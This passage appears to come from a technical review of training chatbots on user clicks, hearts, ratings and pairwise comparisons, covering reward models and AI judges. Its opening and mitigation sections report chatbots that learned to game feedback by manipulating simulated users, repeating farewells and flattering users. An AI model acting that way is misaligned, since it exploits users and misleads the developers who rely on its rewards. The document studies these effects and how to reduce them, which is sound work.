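Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, and the experiments were designed so that manipulation could be rewarded. Published evidence from real products shows milder effects. Meta's model learned to be cheerful and say goodbye, and Han and colleagues report no targeting of vulnerable people. However, they note that reading samples and measuring sentiment can miss finer changes in behaviour, and targeted manipulation would be such a change. Their largest gains in hearts also came from conversations about relationships and companionship, where some users may be emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

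### Ways to use clicks more safely

Developers can correct for uneven feedback by weighting the data. If users click five times as often in casual chats as in coding sessions, each click from a casual chat can get a fifth of the weight of a click from a coding session. The first version of Jung and colleagues' paper also weights thumbs-down answers. In their data, question-answering tasks got far fewer good labels than open-ended chat, so a model could learn to treat a factual question as a sign of a bad answer. They trained a classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label was good. If it gave a prompt a 0.2 chance of a good label, a thumbs-down on that prompt got a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$.

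Together, this weighting and the shifted reference point raised a small model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from 12.2% to 16.2%. Either one alone gave a smaller gain. These labels again came from scores in a dataset. Weighting can correct for the kinds of prompt that attract clicks, but not for the missing opinions of people who never click or for flattery that pleases those who do.

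The mathematics behind Ma and colleagues' correction might also be applied to hearts. Many answers without a heart still pleased their readers, so these answers are unlabelled rather than bad. A developer who uses them as negative examples could subtract the estimated share that readers liked. However, the method usually assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, and answers with hearts are not, because hearts cluster in personal conversations and at the end of chats.

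Adding other rewards limits the damage more directly. When Meta gave hearts a smaller weight, the model kept about a third of the gain with about a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. They suggest going further by counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high. A farewell would then earn a reward when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a question.

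Nie and colleagues removed clicks from reinforcement learning. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons. They used models that predicted a thumbs-up, or whether the user would continue the conversation, only to help rank candidate answers for fine-tuning. Picking the best of $k$ sampled answers can make any particular answer at most $k$ times as probable in one round, so it leaves less room to exploit a flawed score than reinforcement learning does.

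The team also learned to distrust very high scores. For the twelfth version of their chatbot, the reward model scored the new answers higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations with users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning and keeps the win rate below 65%. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, but flattery can also make a chatbot engaging.

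Checks by experts who play no part in training can cover that gap if the experts know what to look for. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem, but their form had no question that would have recorded it, such as "Does the answer praise the plan more than it deserves?" People who can judge the plan are best placed to answer that question. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had worked would bring the label closer to their considered opinion, but it would also yield fewer labels and make it harder to tell which answer was responsible.

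## Single-item labels compared with pairwise comparisons

Users judge one answer when they click, but developers who pay annotators can also show them two answers and ask which is better. The usual argument for doing this is that people judge more reliably when they have something to compare with. Direct tests support this for some tasks, but the advantage shrinks or disappears for others.

### The case for comparisons

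Suppose two answers deserve 5 and 6 out of 10. A strict annotator calls anything below 7 bad, and a lenient one calls anything above 4 good. If each labels one answer, the strict annotator may get the better answer and mark it "bad", while the lenient one marks the worse answer "good". If either annotator compares the two answers, they will choose the better one, because they apply the same standard to both.

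In symbols, annotator $j$ forms an impression of item $i$:

$$I_{ij} = q_i - t_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ is the item's quality, $t_j$ is the annotator's strictness and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a random error. Subtracting one of $j$'s impressions from another removes $t_j$. Suppose one answer is better by 1 point, the random errors have a standard deviation of 1, and strictness varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 2. One person who compares the answers picks the better one 76% of the time. Two people who each rate one answer put them in the right order only 62% of the time, but one person who rates both on a fine enough scale does so 76% of the time. This part of the advantage of comparisons comes from having the same person judge both items, which is also possible with ratings.

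*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports a further advantage, found in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave each item a number, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the items in pairs and chose the larger. The researchers then converted each worker's numbers into comparisons, which cancelled out any constant bias a worker had. The table shows five of the tasks.

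| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Pairwise comparisons produced fewer errors than single-item labels in all seven experiments. The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their error figures show how often workers disagreed. These two tasks are the closest to judging a chatbot's answer, and the advantage of comparing was only five points in one and two points in the other.

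The times cover a whole task, and workers who made comparisons probably had fewer answers to give. Typing a number also takes longer than pressing one of two buttons. In White and colleagues' 20-person study, people gave good-or-bad labels faster than they made comparisons.

### What each format leaves out

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to the rated chatbot answers in HelpSteer2. One example in its annotator guidelines asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One answer says 8 p.m. and the other says 10 p.m., but the correct time is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day. Labeling each answer separately would record that both are wrong, which a preference between them does not.

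Wang and colleagues let annotators choose "neither response is valid". But the usual comparison loss can't use that judgement because it depends only on the difference between two scores, so they excluded those answers from the training data.

In another example, about photosynthesis, both answers are correct, but one is slightly better under the guidelines because it has better formatting and more facts. With binary labels, annotators would mark both answers "good" and the difference would be lost. Even a five-grade scale misses some differences, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

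A reward model trained on comparisons also has no fixed scale. Wang and colleagues' best one gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test, and an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A model trained on ratings mostly gives scores between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful", so developers can use it to remove every answer below 3 from a training set. With the comparison model, they can only pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

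Single-item labels are also easier to extend when an agent starts to behave in new ways. Shah and colleagues note that comparisons determine all the scores only if a chain of comparisons connects every item. If annotators compare early attempts only with each other and late attempts only with each other, the data don't show whether the late attempts are better. Single-item labels can show this, provided annotators don't become stricter as the agent improves.

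### How often ratings and comparisons conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate single answers from Alpaca-7B on a scale of 1 to 7 and independently compare pairs of answers, with "equal" as an option. The preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct comparison for about 60% of pairs, whether people or GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the judgements.

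| Result for a pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference both times | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| A tie both times | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| A tie in one format, a preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the conflicts involve a tie in one format, so the rate of outright reversals is well below 60%. When people expressed a preference in both formats, they favoured the same answer 66% of the time.

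That is still low, but people also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. The two studies used different answers and annotators, so the comparison is rough, but the similar figures suggest that much of the conflict between formats is ordinary inconsistency. Researchers could test this by having the same people repeat both formats and checking whether switching formats causes more reversals than repeating one.

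People may not hold some of these preferences firmly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences.

A reward model can also look better when it is evaluated in the same format as its training labels. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then compared these picks and randomly chosen answers with a reference model's answers. The random answers won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2% and the comparison model's picks 45.1%. When people instead rated each answer separately, the ratings model's picks beat random choice by about 5 points and the comparison model's by about 4. Most reward model benchmarks use comparisons, so they may favour models trained on comparisons.

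### Reward models trained on the same material

Wang and colleagues collected the most closely matched single-answer ratings and pairwise comparisons for language models. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer, and then said which was better and by how much. Removing pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference left 7,118 comparisons. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

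| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |
| Ratings, then pairs derived from the same ratings | 92.9% |
| Comparisons, then ratings | 92.2% |

Ratings and strength-weighted comparisons did about equally well. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so chance could shift a score by half a point or more. For each model, the researchers also reported whichever saved version scored best on this same test. The 0.7-point gain from adding comparisons to ratings is therefore uncertain, although it fits the finding that pairs derived from the ratings added nothing.

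This result is weak evidence about how people rate an answer they see alone. The annotators saw both answers when they gave the ratings, so they could judge each against the other, as in a pairwise comparison. That may be why the difference between two ratings correlated so strongly (0.90) with the stated preference. The experiment mainly tests how to record a judgement once someone has read both answers.

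Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, removed human inconsistency by having a program give all the feedback. They tested six types in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations by a well-trained agent
- corrections, which replace a segment with a better one
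- descriptions, which score a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

The researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 pieces of each type of feedback, then trained a policy on its scores. No type was best on every task. The two types based on groups generally gave the best policies, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Other types often matched or beat comparisons. When the researchers added noise, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

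A joint reward, which averaged the predictions of all six models, matched the best single type for the simulated cheetah but did no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker. Giving more weight to the models that were more certain also failed in some cases. In preliminary tests, combinations of a few selected types did better than all six together.

The study shows how much a learning algorithm can extract from each type of feedback, but it can't show which type people give more accurately. The program always used the same cutoffs between ratings, and the researchers left out the comparisons people would find hardest, those between segments with nearly equal returns.

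### Tests with AI judges

Language models used as annotators also behave differently in the two formats. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, once by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and once by comparing them directly. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 59.8% of pairs, but called only 3.9% of the direct comparisons a tie. Choosing by score achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over random choice, while choosing by comparison achieved 61.2%. The task was made easier by 500 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Comparisons also did not always help when GPT-5 had to choose among four answers.

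Landesberg also found that 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, because some prompts get poor answers from every model. A judge can therefore agree well with the reference overall by recognising difficult prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. A language model has no control over its prompts, so only agreement among answers to the same prompt helps it learn which answer to give, and comparisons within a prompt measure only this kind of agreement.

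Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that an answer's style sways direct comparisons more than separate scores. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the rejected answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. This reversed about 35% of preferences from direct comparisons but only 9% of those from scoring each answer separately. The judges were four open models from 2024, so newer ones may be harder to distract.

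The two studies partly describe the same behaviour. In another of Tripathi and colleagues' tests, where both answers followed every formatting instruction, the judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of pairs but called only 2% to 7% ties when comparing the answers directly. Comparisons detect smaller differences than scores do, which is useful when one answer is a real improvement but a drawback when the answers differ only in tone.

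Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 8% to 11% of cases with two Llama 3 models. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that an AI judge sometimes prefers the answer it scored lower. Single scores can't form a cycle, but they are also unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), when AI judges scored the same answer repeatedly, at least a fifth of the scores differed from the most common one.

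### Combining the formats

The simplest hybrid turns ratings into pairs. If one answer has a 4 and another has a 2, the first is recorded as preferred. Ten rated answers to a prompt give up to 45 pairs without further annotation, but these pairs contain no information beyond the ratings, and tied pairs are lost. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train a language model directly on each kind of pair. The model won 40.4% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval test when trained on pairs that annotators had compared, and 32.6% when trained on pairs derived from ratings.

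Another option is to ask how much better one answer is. Let $\Delta$ be the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, and let $m$ be the stated strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Developers have used two simple changes to the comparison loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

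Suppose the annotator says "much better" and the model predicts a score difference of 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. The scaled loss makes the pair count three times, while the margin loss pushes the model to separate the scores by more than 3. A third change treats the strength as a probability. If "much better" means a 0.95 chance that the preferred answer is better, the loss is lowest at a difference of 2.94. The developers choose the multiplier, the margin and the probability.

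Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data. If $s$ is the score of answer A minus that of answer B, the probability of a grade is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - s)$$

where $\zeta_{\text{lower}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{upper}}$ are the grade's boundaries. Take five grades with boundaries at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a difference of 2. The probabilities are 0.27 for "A much better", 0.46 for "A slightly better", 0.22 for "equal" and 0.05 for the two grades that favour B. Training adjusts the scores and boundaries together, with a penalty that stops the boundaries from growing without limit.

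The researchers tested this on three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their main version had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations, so it is a good default but not clearly the best. It predicted the strength of held-out preferences to within one grade 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained with the three simpler losses, with boundaries fitted afterwards, reached at most 48.7%.

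These methods assume that the stated strength of a preference is informative, whereas Xu and colleagues' theoretical argument for discarding it treats it as pure noise. The human data support using it. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, the helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points for 93.4% of strong preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones, though with only 75 comparisons, that gap could be due to chance.

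Even graded comparisons leave the zero of the scale undefined. A joint loss can fix it by training one score on both kinds of data:

$$L = L_{\text{comparison}} + \lambda L_{\text{label}}$$

Suppose comparisons place three answers one point apart. If annotators label the first two "good" and the third "bad", the label loss shifts the scores so that zero falls between the second and third, for example to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Safe RLHF's cost model works this way. The designers choose $\lambda$. They also need labels on answers to many prompts, because comparisons within one prompt don't fix the zero for another.

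Wang and colleagues trained on the two kinds of data in sequence. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons gave the best result in their table. The reverse order did worse than training on ratings alone, which they attribute to a mismatch in scale. The comparison model's scores could be as low as −35 and the ratings ran from 0 to 4, so the second stage began with very large errors.

### Choosing a format

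Comparisons are most useful when the items are similar but one is noticeably better. GPT-5's comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that the size of the difference also affects how consistent AI judges are and how often they disagree with people. If the items are practically equal, a forced choice may record only a reaction to style, so annotators need an "equal" option. If one item is far better, everyone chooses it, and the data don't show whether it is better by 5 points or 50. Separate labels are safer when the items have no common starting point, for example when two robots begin in different rooms.

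Comparisons also help annotators who don't have a reliable scale. Most people can tell which of two cities is further away without knowing either distance in kilometres. An expert, or a novice with clear written criteria, can often judge an item by itself. Neither format helps an annotator who can't recognise the error.

On a tight budget, reading time matters more than clicking time. Suppose an annotator takes a minute to read an answer, five seconds to make each label or comparison, and no time to switch between tasks. In an hour, they can label about 55 answers or compare about 29 pairs. If they also label both answers in each pair, they can still finish about 27 pairs, so it makes sense to collect both kinds of judgement for long answers. For one-second robot clips, though, two labels and a comparison could take nearly three times as long as one judgement.

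Shah and colleagues recommend choosing between single-item labels and pairwise comparisons after a small trial in which people judge items with known answers in both formats. Their theory shows that comparisons give better estimates when the noise in them is low enough, but its bounds are too wide to determine that threshold in advance. The trial should also measure the time per judgement.

When the system has to meet an absolute standard, such as never giving instructions for a weapon, developers need single-item labels even if comparisons are more consistent.
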